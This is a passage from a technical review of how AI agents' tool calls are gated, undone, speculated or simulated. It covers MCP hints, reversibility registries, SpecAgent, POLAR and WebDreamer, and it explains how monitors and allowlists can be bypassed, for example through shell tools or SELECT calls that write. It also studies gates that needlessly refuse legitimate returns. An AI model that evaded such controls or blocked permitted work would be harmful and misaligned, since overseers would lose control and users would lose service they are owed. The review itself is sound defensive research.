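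Listing tools by hand is practical for a small catalogue. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts the 69 tools of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that write or act on the outside world, and one that fetches web pages. The web tool has its own category because the address it requests can carry private data to an outside server. It is also risky during a search because some "Delete" links take effect as soon as a program opens them.

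### The hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A server publishes a list of tools, and the user's application calls them on the model's behalf. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains four optional labels that a server can attach to each tool.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
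| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite, not just add | true |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| Open-world | The tool interacts with outside parties or systems | true |

An application should therefore assume the worst about a tool without labels. For a search, this amounts to default-deny.

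Of the four hints, only the read-only hint can by itself justify exploring a tool. "Destructive" is contrasted here with "additive", and "place_order" only adds an order, so a server could truthfully declare it non-destructive. The same is true of a tool that sends messages. None of the hints indicates whether the agent can undo or compensate for a change.

The Model Context Protocol requires applications to treat a server's hints about its tools as untrusted unless the server is trusted, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. The protocol's documentation page *Class ToolAnnotations* advises applications never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

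The blog post also distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint is useful even if some servers get it wrong. A label that is useful only when true is a contract, and permissions or the software that runs the tool should guarantee it. Exploration needs a contract, because one false "read-only" label is enough for a search to place an order. An operator could still use the hints to draft an allowlist and then check each entry.

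The program has to enforce the list, because showing the labels to the model may not be enough. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models to ask before destructive calls. When the tools were new to the models, adding effect labels to the tool descriptions made only a small difference to how often they asked. Applications often ignore the labels too. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, found that in 39 of 41 open-source applications and toolkits, a destructive label made no difference to whether an ordinary call went ahead.

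### How many tools have labels, and whether the labels are true

The proportion of tools without labels depends heavily on the sample. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started randomly chosen servers from the official registry and found no labels on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports labels on 325 of 1,856 tools, which leaves 82.5% unlabelled.

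Trofimov and Novikov counted 98,291 tools on servers reachable over the internet, and 26.0% had no labels. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and sets all four labels on every one. Excluding that publisher, 47.2% of the tools had no labels. A label set by a template is weak evidence that anyone considered that particular tool.

Every server in Afsar's sample labelled either all or none of its tools. Of the 194 servers with tools, 122 labelled none, so a search that relied on labels couldn't use any of those servers' tools during exploration.

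The opposite policy, exploring everything except tools labelled destructive, would be much worse. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor any confirmation step on the server. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 43% to 88%, but even 43% would make the policy unusable.

Yao and colleagues also paired destructive tools with 25 applications and found that in 60.7% of pairs, nothing required a person's approval by default. Under default-deny, with every application asking about each tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. The tools in the remaining pairs are labelled read-only or non-destructive. Counting destructive tools that the initial screening missed raises this share to at least 10.6%. A search that accepted only the read-only label would also exclude some of these tools.

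In the same calculation, caution would raise the share of pairs in which the application asks the user about a harmless tool from 32.5% to 82.6%. In a search, each of these pairs would be a needless exclusion. The rate for harmless tools in general may differ, because these figures cover only tools that a screening program had flagged.

Written descriptions are not fully reliable either. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 17,030 tools and found 1,907 mismatches. Most concerned the tool's purpose, but about a quarter (2.8% of the tools checked) were undeclared side effects, including data leaks, heavy use of computing resources and changes to stored data. An operator who builds an allowlist from descriptions alone will let some of these tools through.

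### The Reversibility Classes registry

For *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) built a registry that labels 536 tools on 20 MCP servers by how far their effects can be undone. A tool belongs in R1 only if the earlier state is on record, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The program treats unknown tools as R4 unless a trusted server's hints place them lower.

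The last column of the table comes from a review of 150 tools, in which Sufi checked the draft labels with help from an AI system.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Labels the review kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | No effect on external state | 333 (62.1%) | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state | 31 (5.8%) | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | 18 (3.4%) | 5 of 16 |
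| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 (7.3%) | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 (21.5%) | 30 of 34 |

A search could branch freely on R0 tools, and on R1 tools if it undid each change first. R3 and R4 both count as irreversible for the agent.

Waghmare and Sufi then compared the registry with the servers' own MCP hints. They used the hints to class read-only tools as R0, open-world tools that can write as R4, and the rest as R1 or R3 depending on the destructive hint. These classes differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. They set the threshold for asking the user at R2. The hints placed 20 tools below this threshold that belonged above it according to the registry, and 41 tools above it that belonged below.

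An exploration allowlist needs a stricter threshold, one that admits only R0 tools. Servers had labelled 292 of the comparable tools read-only, but the registry puts 12 of these in other classes, including 10 in R4. If the registry is right, 3.4% of the tools on an allowlist based on the servers' labels could do something irreversible. The threshold in the shopping example was a 1% chance per action, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a tool that can do something irreversible may only read on most calls. The same allowlist would also exclude 23 of the 303 tools that the registry labels R0.

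### Why these figures are not error rates

The comparison with hints, like the 37% figure for WebOperator's rules, only measures how often two fallible sources agree. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance and describe its entries as drafts. The conversion also creates some disagreements because the hints can't express compensation, so all 13 comparable R2 tools count as disagreements whatever their servers declared.

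The review can't settle which side is right. Of its 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were more serious and six were less serious. The matches don't show agreement between independent judges, because Sufi co-authored the registry and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them.

The 51% match rate also does not represent the whole registry. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so it overrepresented the hardest classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match rate to about 74%.

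Many differences came from the definitions. The registry classifies a change by whether the agent can reverse it, even if the change also notifies someone, so a reviewer who counts the notification as an effect will choose a more serious class. The ratings also depended on who would carry out the recovery and whether it might fail.

Most R0 labels stayed the same after review, although three of the 34 moved to R4. Almost all R1 labels changed, with 15 moving to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. An allowlist limited to R0 therefore has much better support than one that also includes R1, and leaving out R1 loses little because it contains under 6% of the tools.

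### What a tool's name leaves out

A label for a whole tool has to cover everything the tool can do. The AI system in the review suggested R0 for the tool "browser_find", overlooking an option that saves the results to a file. The tool is harmless without that option, but using it may overwrite something on the disk.

A database tool that runs SQL can look up a customer in one call and delete every customer in the next. Shi and colleagues found one with the description "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database," but its code ran any command it received and saved the changes.

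Allowing only commands that begin with SELECT, the keyword for reading, doesn't prevent all writes, because a SELECT command can call functions that write. If the shop's database has a function for cancelling orders, "SELECT cancel_order(17)" cancels order 17.

Waghmare and Sufi classify each tool by its most serious effect, then use rules about arguments to lower the class for particular kinds of call. They recommend that each rule describe a narrow form known to be safe instead of checking that dangerous words are absent. For example, a rule could permit SELECT commands that read named columns from approved tables and call no functions. A call that matches no rule keeps the tool's original class. The operator could also use a read-only database account during the search, which protects the data even if a rule is wrong.

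The registry's program gave the expected class in all 738 checks of such rules. But the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows the rules, not whether the rules are right. There were far fewer tests of real effects. Two previews of file edits left the files unchanged, and three simple queries left a test database's rows unchanged.

A shell tool, which runs any command on the computer, defeats most lists of forbidden tools. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examines a coding agent with 143 tools and ten types of effect, such as writing files. For each type, the test removed every tool declared to have that effect, except the shell. Five of the ten types were still possible through the shell. An allowlist can leave the shell out, but a coding agent then loses most of its ability to explore.

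doover, a program that makes shell commands undoable, takes the approach of argument rules. It works out which files a command affects and looks the command up in a list of 66 rules. If it can't account for part of a command, it treats the command as potentially destructive.

Declarations can also specify which records a call affects. In Kovalenko and Redchych's system, the tool for updating a calendar event is declared to read and write only the event named in its input. If that declaration is complete, a search that re-roots after the agent changes event 17 would need to discard only the branches that depend on that event.

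### When a declared undo fails

An R1 label indicates that the agent can restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether this was true for files, the version-control program Git and SQLite databases. They chose cases likely to reveal problems and ran each on two or four small examples, so the results show that an undo can fail, but not how often.

In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, and sometimes someone else edited it afterwards. The table shows the result of undoing the agent's edit with each of three methods.

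| Later edit by someone else | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | restores the file | restores the file | restores the file |
| In another paragraph | erases the later edit | leaves the file alone | removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | erases the later edit | leaves the file alone | leaves the file alone |

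The registry labels Git's commit tool R1. A commit records a new version of a project, and the documented undo moves the project back one version while keeping the files. The undo worked for ordinary commits. During an unfinished merge of two lines of work, it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk.

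In the SQLite tests, an undo returned the database to its exact original state but destroyed another user's data. The agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table, along with the row. A search that checks its backtracking by comparing the restored state with a saved one would count this as a success. The risk is greater if the search runs several branches at once on the same database, because each branch can then erase the others' work.

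The safer methods check for later changes and do not undo the action if they find any. The search then has to continue from the current state, as it would after an irreversible action.

Preparation can also make a change more reversible than its label suggests. The tool that writes to SQLite databases is labelled R4 and commits its changes before the call returns. But when the test program saved the old values first, it could restore them without disturbing later changes to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the program left the new value in place.

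The registry lets an operator lower a tool to R1 on this basis if the operator specifies what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the save fails, the tool returns to its original class. In the file tests, the program then withheld the edit. A saved copy cannot justify exploring a call that sends information to someone else.

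## Experiments with gates in running agents: the price of each kind of error

A gate is a program that enforces an allowlist while the agent is acting. It can hold an unlisted action until the agent commits to it, or refuse the action altogether. Researchers have tested both kinds of gate, but mostly in agents that follow one line of action instead of searching a tree. Most tests of holding come from work on making agents faster.

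### Running a tool call before the model chooses it

An agent spends much of its time waiting, because the model can't continue until the tool it has called returns a result. Speculative execution saves some of this time by predicting the next tool call and running it before the main model has confirmed it. Nichols, Jekel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*, describe a simple version:

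1. The program sends the conversation to the main model and to a smaller, faster one.
2. The small model finishes first and proposes a tool call. The program starts running it and keeps the result.
3. The main model finishes and proposes its own call.
4. If the two calls match, the program uses the stored result. Otherwise, it discards the result and runs the main model's call.

Suppose the main model takes *G* seconds, the small one *g* seconds and the tool *T* seconds, and a share *α* of the predictions match. A step normally takes *G* + *T*. With speculation, the average is

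*α* × max(*G*, *g* + *T*) + (1 − *α*)(*G* + *T*).

If *G* and *T* are both 4 seconds, *g* is 1 second and half the predictions match, the average falls from 8 seconds to 6.5. This method can never quite double the agent's speed, because at best the shorter of the two waits happens entirely during the longer one.

Speculation, like tree search, runs actions whose results it may discard. If the small model wrongly predicts "view_basket", the program wastes a little computing time. If it wrongly predicts "place_order", the order remains placed even if the program discards the confirmation. Nichols and colleagues therefore limit speculation to tools that use few resources and neither depend on nor change stored state, unless the system can undo changes. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs predicted changes in isolated copies, while *AOSpec* (2026) holds back only the effects it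 can't isolate.

Wrong predictions are common. In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict their own next tool call, and counted a prediction as correct only if the tool and all its inputs matched. Training raised the better of two models' average hit rate from 33.2% to 66.3%, which still left a third of its predictions wrong. Ji and colleagues also assume that predicted calls change nothing, but *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) points out that even a discarded read can leave traces, since outside services still receive the request.

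Needless exclusions do less harm in speculation than in tree search. If the program holds back a harmless call during speculation, the main model can still make it a few seconds later, but a tree search that excludes a harmless action may never reach the page it leads to.

### Why confidence is a poor substitute for a label

*SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) predicts tool calls from a memory of each user's earlier ones. This works well for users who repeat their requests. But if a customer who ordered three cans of peaches last week asks for four this week, the requests look almost identical, and running the stored call places the wrong order.

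Song and colleagues simulated three policies for running predicted calls early. The simulation had 14 tools with irreversible side effects, such as transferring money, and seven safe ones. Each stream contained 400 calls, 45% of them to unsafe tools, and the prediction was always the user's previous call to the same tool. The figures are averages over five random streams. The third column is the published totals minus the calls to safe tools.

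| Policy | Wrong irreversible actions | Correct unsafe calls run early | Calls to safe tools run early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run every prediction | 124 | 41 | 214 |
| Run unsafe predictions only if confidence exceeds 0.7 | 40 | 30 | 214 |
| Hold every call to an unsafe tool | 0 | 0 | 214 |

Confidence here means the similarity between the new request and the stored one. The confidence gate prevented 84 of the 124 wrong actions, but 40 of the 70 unsafe calls that it let through were still wrong. Holding every unsafe call would avoid these 40 mistakes but give up 30 correct early calls. This is worthwhile if a mistake is more than three-quarters as bad as the delay that a correct early call avoids, and a misdirected bank transfer is far worse than a delay of a few seconds.

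A higher threshold would not reliably solve the problem. When Song and colleagues replayed requests from a tool-calling benchmark, wrong predictions had similarities as high as 0.9995, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through 33% to 60% of them. A tree search that relies on its value scores has the same problem. In the WebOperator example, "Place Order" had the highest score on the checkout page, but that score did not measure whether the click could be undone.

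The zero in the last row follows from the simulation's design, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The gate checks a flag on each tool, and only tools flagged as unsafe can do harm in the simulation, so a gate that holds all of them can't let a harmful call through. The experiment therefore measures how many correct calls the gate delays, about 41 per stream, assuming every flag is right. If a designer had wrongly flagged one of the 14 unsafe tools as safe, and the streams used all 14 equally often, the gate would have let through about nine wrong actions per stream. The audits of MCP hints suggest that such mistakes do occur.

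The definition of the flag also matters. Song and colleagues let a tool count as safe if its effects are compensable, so a program following this rule could book a ticket on a guess and then cancel it for a fee. A tree search might incur that fee in every abandoned branch.

### Holding changes until the request is complete

Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, built an agent that starts work before the user has finished the sentence. They sorted its tools by hand into those that only read and those that change something. A customer might say, "Order three cans of peaches, no, pears." The agent can look up peaches at once, but the program holds the order. After the correction, the model rewrites or removes the held call, so the order for peaches never runs.

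The program releases held calls once the user has finished speaking and the model has either moved on to a new tool call or paused, which indicates that it has no more corrections to make. Hooper and colleagues compare this to a processor, which may read from memory on a guess but waits to write until it has confirmed the instruction.

The experiments tested the agent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, and TinyAgent, a set of personal-assistant tasks on a simulated laptop. The comparison agent waited for the whole request before starting.

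| Model | Tasks | Accuracy, waiting | Accuracy, starting early | Delay, waiting | Delay, starting early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Realtime | HotpotQA | 71.6% | 71.0% | 4.5 s | 3.6 s |
| OpenAI Realtime | TinyAgent | 54.9% | 53.2% | 7.6 s | 4.4 s |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 68.6% | 67.5% | 2.7 s | 1.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TinyAgent | 65.6% | 62.1% | 4.1 s | 2.5 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HotpotQA | 70.4% | 68.7% | 2.3 s | 1.1 s |
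| Llama-3.2-3B | TinyAgent | 66.8% | 65.2% | 5.0 s | 2.5 s |

The agent responded 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast and lost 0.6 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The losses on HotpotQA can't come from holding changes, because the agent only searches there. They more likely come from reasoning about unfinished sentences. Hooper and colleagues didn't test a version that ran changes early, so we can't tell how many wrong changes the gate prevented. But the results show that an agent can hold every change and still save a lot of time by starting its reads early.

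### A strong model that reviews each change

In Hooper and colleagues' agent, the model that proposes a change also decides when it is final. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, give the decision to a second model. In their system, SpecAgent, a small "weak" model does most of the work and a large "strong" one reviews it:

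1. The weak model runs read-only calls freely.
2. When it proposes an action that changes something, the program holds that action.
3. The strong model reads the steps taken since the last review and accepts them up to the first mistake.
4. If it accepts them all, the program runs the held action. Otherwise, the program discards the rest, and the strong model supplies a replacement for the first rejected step.

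In the shopping example, the weak model might read the basket and the delivery options, then propose "place_order" with express delivery still selected. The strong model could accept both reads, reject the order and call "set_delivery" instead.

Wang and colleagues used Qwen models with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters. Two of their test sets come from τ²-bench, where an agent calls tools to serve simulated customers and must follow a company's written policy. AutomationBench covers office workflows, and the VitaBench tasks cover food delivery. The last column gives SpecAgent's running time as a share of the time the strong model needed alone.

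| Benchmark | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | SpecAgent | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench airline | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 41% |
| τ²-bench retail | 80.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 54% |
| AutomationBench | 6.8% | 15.2% | 10.5% | 57% |
| VitaBench | 34.0% | 48.0% | 44.5% | 69% |

On τ²-bench, SpecAgent's success rates are close to the strong model's, although with only 50 airline tasks the true difference could be about five points either way. On the other two benchmarks, it closed 44% and 75% of the gap between the weak and strong models. The time saving depends on the weak model being much faster. In a further test with the weak model on a local graphics card and the strong models in the cloud, SpecAgent was slower than the strong model in two of three cases.

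An ablation study on the retail tasks tested two versions of a gate that stops too much. In one, the program also held the agent's replies to the customer, and in the other, the strong model also reviewed reads. Either change more than tripled the number of calls to the strong model, lowered success, and made the agent take 2.5 to 3 times as long, which was slower than using the strong model alone. Needless checks therefore hurt performance even when the reviewer can approve the action straight away.

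SpecAgent exempts replies, even though it can't undo them. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that a reply leaves the database unchanged. But an agent that wrongly tells a customer a refund is on its way may cause trouble outside the database.

Wang and colleagues also ran the published code of an earlier method, Speculative Actions. While the agent waits for the customer, this code predicts the next message and acts on the prediction for up to five steps, which aren't limited to reads. With the strong model as the main agent, the success rate was 72.0% on airline tasks and 48.5% on retail tasks, compared with 86.0% and 88.6% for the strong model alone. The method's paper says early actions should be idempotent, reversible or isolated, but the code doesn't enforce this.

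Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring what happens when a gate is missing. But its results may also reflect a second problem. The code adds the results of its guesses to the conversation without checking them against the customer's real message, so a wrong guess could confuse the agent even if it changed no records. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how much each problem contributed.

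### Refusing what the agent cannot undo

SpecAgent decides when to check an action based on whether the action only reads something or changes it. The strong model then decides whether to run the action based on whether it suits the task. POLAR, by Kang and colleagues, also uses reversibility to decide whether to run an action, and refuses actions that it judges too hard to undo.

A person first labels each tool with one of five relations. In the table, *w* is the person's confidence in the label and *l* is the loss that remains after compensation, both from 0 to 1.

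| Tier | Relation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes the action | *w* |
| T2 | The agent can undo the action while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for the action at a loss | *w* × (1 − *l*) |
| T4 | The action uses up something the agent can't replace | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

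When the agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. It refuses the change if this score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. For example, rebooking a cancelled flight produces a new reservation number, so it compensates for the cancellation without fully reversing it. With *w* = 0.95, POLAR allows the cancellation if the loss is 0.1 (a score of 0.855) but refuses it if the loss is 0.2 (a score of 0.76). POLAR never runs the reverse steps to check that they work.

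Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, attempting 150 runs for each combination. They also tested a gate adapted from InferAct, which uses a model to infer whether an agent's actions match what the user wants. The adapted gate normally makes two calls to GPT-4o-mini for each proposed change and blocks the change if a call fails. The table gives the mean reward, roughly the share of tasks completed correctly.

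| Model | Airline: no gate | Airline: InferAct-style | Airline: POLAR | Retail: no gate | Retail: InferAct-style | Retail: POLAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | 0.393 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.113 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 | 0.402 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 | 0.333 | 0.387 | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.478 | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.076 |
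| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | 0.423 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.401 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | 0.527 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.349 | 0.173 |

POLAR raised the reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, while the two strongest lost reward there and lost much more on retail tasks. Some of these differences may be due to chance. When Kang and colleagues compared the same tasks and runs with and without the gate, the 95% confidence interval for the change in reward was entirely above zero in four combinations and entirely below zero in another four. The other ten were inconclusive.

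The InferAct-style gate raised the reward in 9 of the 18 combinations. It did worse than POLAR with every model on airline tasks, but better with five of the six models on both retail and telecom tasks. With gpt-oss-120B on retail tasks, it lowered the reward by 0.054, compared with 0.242 for POLAR. These results fit the idea that a gate should let through changes the customer has asked for, but they don't establish it, because the two gates used different information. Kang and colleagues also don't present their adaptation as a faithful reproduction of InferAct.

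### Why refusal helped on airline tasks and hurt on retail tasks

An agent can pass some airline tasks by doing nothing. For example, if a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel, the database should stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks of the original τ-bench, but only 6% on its retail tasks. The four models that gained from POLAR had scored between 28% and 37% on airline tasks without a gate. If doing nothing scores about as well on the newer benchmark, these models could have gained just by doing less.

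One of Kang and colleagues' tests supports this explanation. They limited POLAR to exact inverses (the T1 relation). No airline tool has an exact inverse, so this version refused almost every change. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the airline reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. The reversibility scores may therefore contribute little or nothing to the gain.

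On retail tasks, the agent usually has to change something. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which it labels as outside effects with a score of 0. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked 150 return calls and 103 exchange calls. Customers often have a legitimate reason to return goods, and Kang and colleagues consider these blocked calls a plausible cause of the losses.

When POLAR refuses an action, it replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal. If the customer needs a return, the agent can't complete the task while the gate blocks the return tool, no matter how much extra time it has. A gate that only delays the return lets the agent finish checking the order and then submit the return once.

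The same difference appears in the shopping example. Keeping "Place Order" out of the search loses about 5 pence, the average value of exploring one action, and the agent can still place the order afterwards. Refusing the click loses the whole task, worth £10. The order is already known to be hard to undo, so a gate at this point needs to estimate whether the order is wrong. If a wrong order costs £4.95 to send back, the threshold rule favours refusal only when the probability of a mistake exceeds about 67%.

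A gate could also ask the customer to confirm the action. POLAR includes this option, but Kang and colleagues found their surviving records too inconsistent to compare confirmation with refusal.

### Refusing what the policy forbids

Refusal can work well when the gate checks the right condition. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, also tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Their gates compare a proposed change with the company's rules and the database records. For example, before allowing a cancellation, one gate checks the fare, the booking time, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. If a gate rejects a change, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

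With GPT-4o-mini, the gates raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although Reddy and colleagues ran each task only five times and did not repeat this test. By contrast, POLAR lowered the airline scores of its two strongest models. The studies used different models and setups, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to the condition the gates checked. That condition could still matter, because an irreversible cancellation may be what the customer needs, while a forbidden one is always a mistake in these tasks.

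Most of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which made no false alarms in 161 rejections. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. Needless refusals probably did less damage here than in POLAR because the agent could respond to the reason for a refusal and continue. Reddy and colleagues also let an action through if the gate crashes, while the InferAct-style gate blocks it, which is safer in a tree search.

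### Why reward does not count prevented harm

The reward in τ²-bench depends mainly on whether the database ends in the correct state. A wrong change and a missing one both count as failures, even though they affect the customer very differently.

| What the task requires | What happens | Reward | Harm to the customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse a cancellation | The agent cancels the flight | 0 | A lost booking |
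| Refuse a cancellation | The agent changes nothing | 1 | None |
| Return a jacket | The agent returns the jacket | 1 | None |
| Return a jacket | The agent returns the shoes instead | 0 | An unwanted return |
| Return a jacket | The gate blocks the return | 0 | A delay, or a call to a person |

A gate that stops the agent from returning the shoes prevents harm without raising the reward. Without a gate, gpt-oss-120B would fail about 55 of 100 retail tasks, and some of these failures might include a wrong return or exchange. POLAR reduced successes from about 46 to 21. If preventing one harmful mistake is worth as much as completing one task, POLAR would have to prevent at least 24 mistakes to make up for the lost successes. The reward doesn't measure whether it did, and nobody labelled the 1,745 actions POLAR blocked across all its runs as harmful or harmless.

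Needless refusals are easier to count. A tester can pass each correct change in the benchmark's reference solutions through the gate and see which ones it blocks. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports such a test for a gate on airline tasks. The gate blocked none of 49 correct changes in the current version of the tasks and one of 55 in an older version. In that case, the reference solution itself broke the cancellation policy. With 49 examples, the true rate of needless refusals could still be as high as about 6%. The same test on POLAR would show how many of the required returns and exchanges it blocks.

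*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) counted both kinds of error in 2,160 runs on airline and retail tasks. A simple program compared whether each task called for a change with whether the agent had made one. This separates two failures that the reward combines: making a change the task didn't call for, and failing to make one it did.

Without gates, agents made a change when they should have made none in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. If POLAR's agents behaved similarly, POLAR had few such mistakes to prevent on retail tasks and many legitimate changes it could wrongly block. However, Im's program doesn't check whether the agent made the right change when one was required, so it would accept the returned shoes or an order with express delivery.

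Asking a language model to read the conversation would not have filled this gap. Of 120 hand-labelled runs, 11 contained a forbidden change. The standard model judge approved at least ten of those 11, and a stronger judge approved six. When given the written policy, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct runs.

Im tested gates that checked the evidence for a change, returned a rejected change to the agent for correction, or stopped the run and handed it to a person. None significantly reduced the number of forbidden changes. In the runs that Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that left out details such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

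## Experiments that simulate or isolate an action instead of excluding it

A gate that blocks "Place Order" until the agent commits to it also prevents the agent from seeing the result during the search. The agent can still compare such an action with its alternatives if a model predicts the outcome, or if the program runs the action in an isolated copy of the environment and applies the changes to the real one only if the agent chooses that branch. A model can make a prediction for any action, though it may be wrong, while an isolated run gives a real result only for effects that stay inside the copy.

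### WebDreamer: predicting each click

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a web agent that simulates the results of its candidate actions on each page.

1. Propose: a model suggests several actions and then drops the irrelevant ones.
2. Imagine: for each remaining action, a world model writes a short description of how the page would change.
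3. Score: GPT-4o rates each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several ratings.
4. Execute: the agent performs only the action with the highest score, reads the real page and starts again.

Gu and colleagues argue that live websites undermine backtracking, because a single shop can involve submitting orders, creating accounts and changing privacy settings. They therefore compared WebDreamer with Koh and colleagues' tree search only on VisualWebArena, using 233 of its tasks. All three agents in the table used GPT-4o, and the ranges cover the benchmark's three sites.

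| | One action at a time | WebDreamer | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Actions per task | 3.4–5.1 | 4.1–5.2 | 9.9–13.6 |
| Time per task | 68–88 s | 179–234 s | 749–972 s |

WebDreamer solved about six fewer tasks than tree search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gu and colleagues report that it was 4–5 times faster. On live websites, where they couldn't run tree search, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on one set of 100 tasks and from 20.2% to 25.0% on another set of 104.

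The predictions seem to matter, because the agent improved only a little when GPT-4o rated the candidate actions without them. Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking one step ahead. The model kept proposing useful-sounding actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every branch began to look promising.

In the shopping example, WebDreamer could compare all five candidate actions on the checkout page without placing an order. It would then execute the one with the highest score, which could still be the wrong one. The predicted outcome "The shop confirms the order" sounds like a completed task and might score 1, while choosing standard delivery is only on track and scores 0.5. In that case, the agent would order with express delivery. Simulation prevents orders that a search places only to see the result, but WebDreamer has no separate rule against committing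 too early.

### How accurate the early predictions were

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a similar agent in *Web Agents with World Models*. Their motivating example was an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. They first tested whether models could predict the result of an action. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a page, an action and two possible next pages. The models picked the right page 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

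They also asked models to pick the correct action from ten candidates. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 73% when it saw the actual page each action led to. Accurate predictions of these pages would therefore have helped, but the models of the time couldn't make them.

Chae and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 14,000 examples from WebArena. Its predictions raised GPT-4o's success rate on the benchmark from 12.8% to 16.6%, while tree search had raised it from 15.0% to 19.2%. The agent using these predictions took 140 seconds per task, compared with 748 for the tree search agent. Its model calls also cost 6.8 times less, partly because the tree search agent also processed screenshots.

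Chae and colleagues sorted 50 flawed predictions by type. Of these, 42% included something made up, such as a product the shop didn't sell, 26% were wrong about how a page element worked, and 24% were correct but too general. Overly general predictions are a particular problem for irreversible actions, because a prediction that the user will see "order-related" functions could be true whether the click opens the order history or places an order.

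### What later simulators achieve

Simulators have improved a lot since 2024. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained one on over a million recorded interactions, mostly from the open web. A model then judged how accurately each simulator tested predicted the effect of an action. The largest WebWorld simulator scored 71.0%, compared with 71.3% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 59.5% for GPT-4o.

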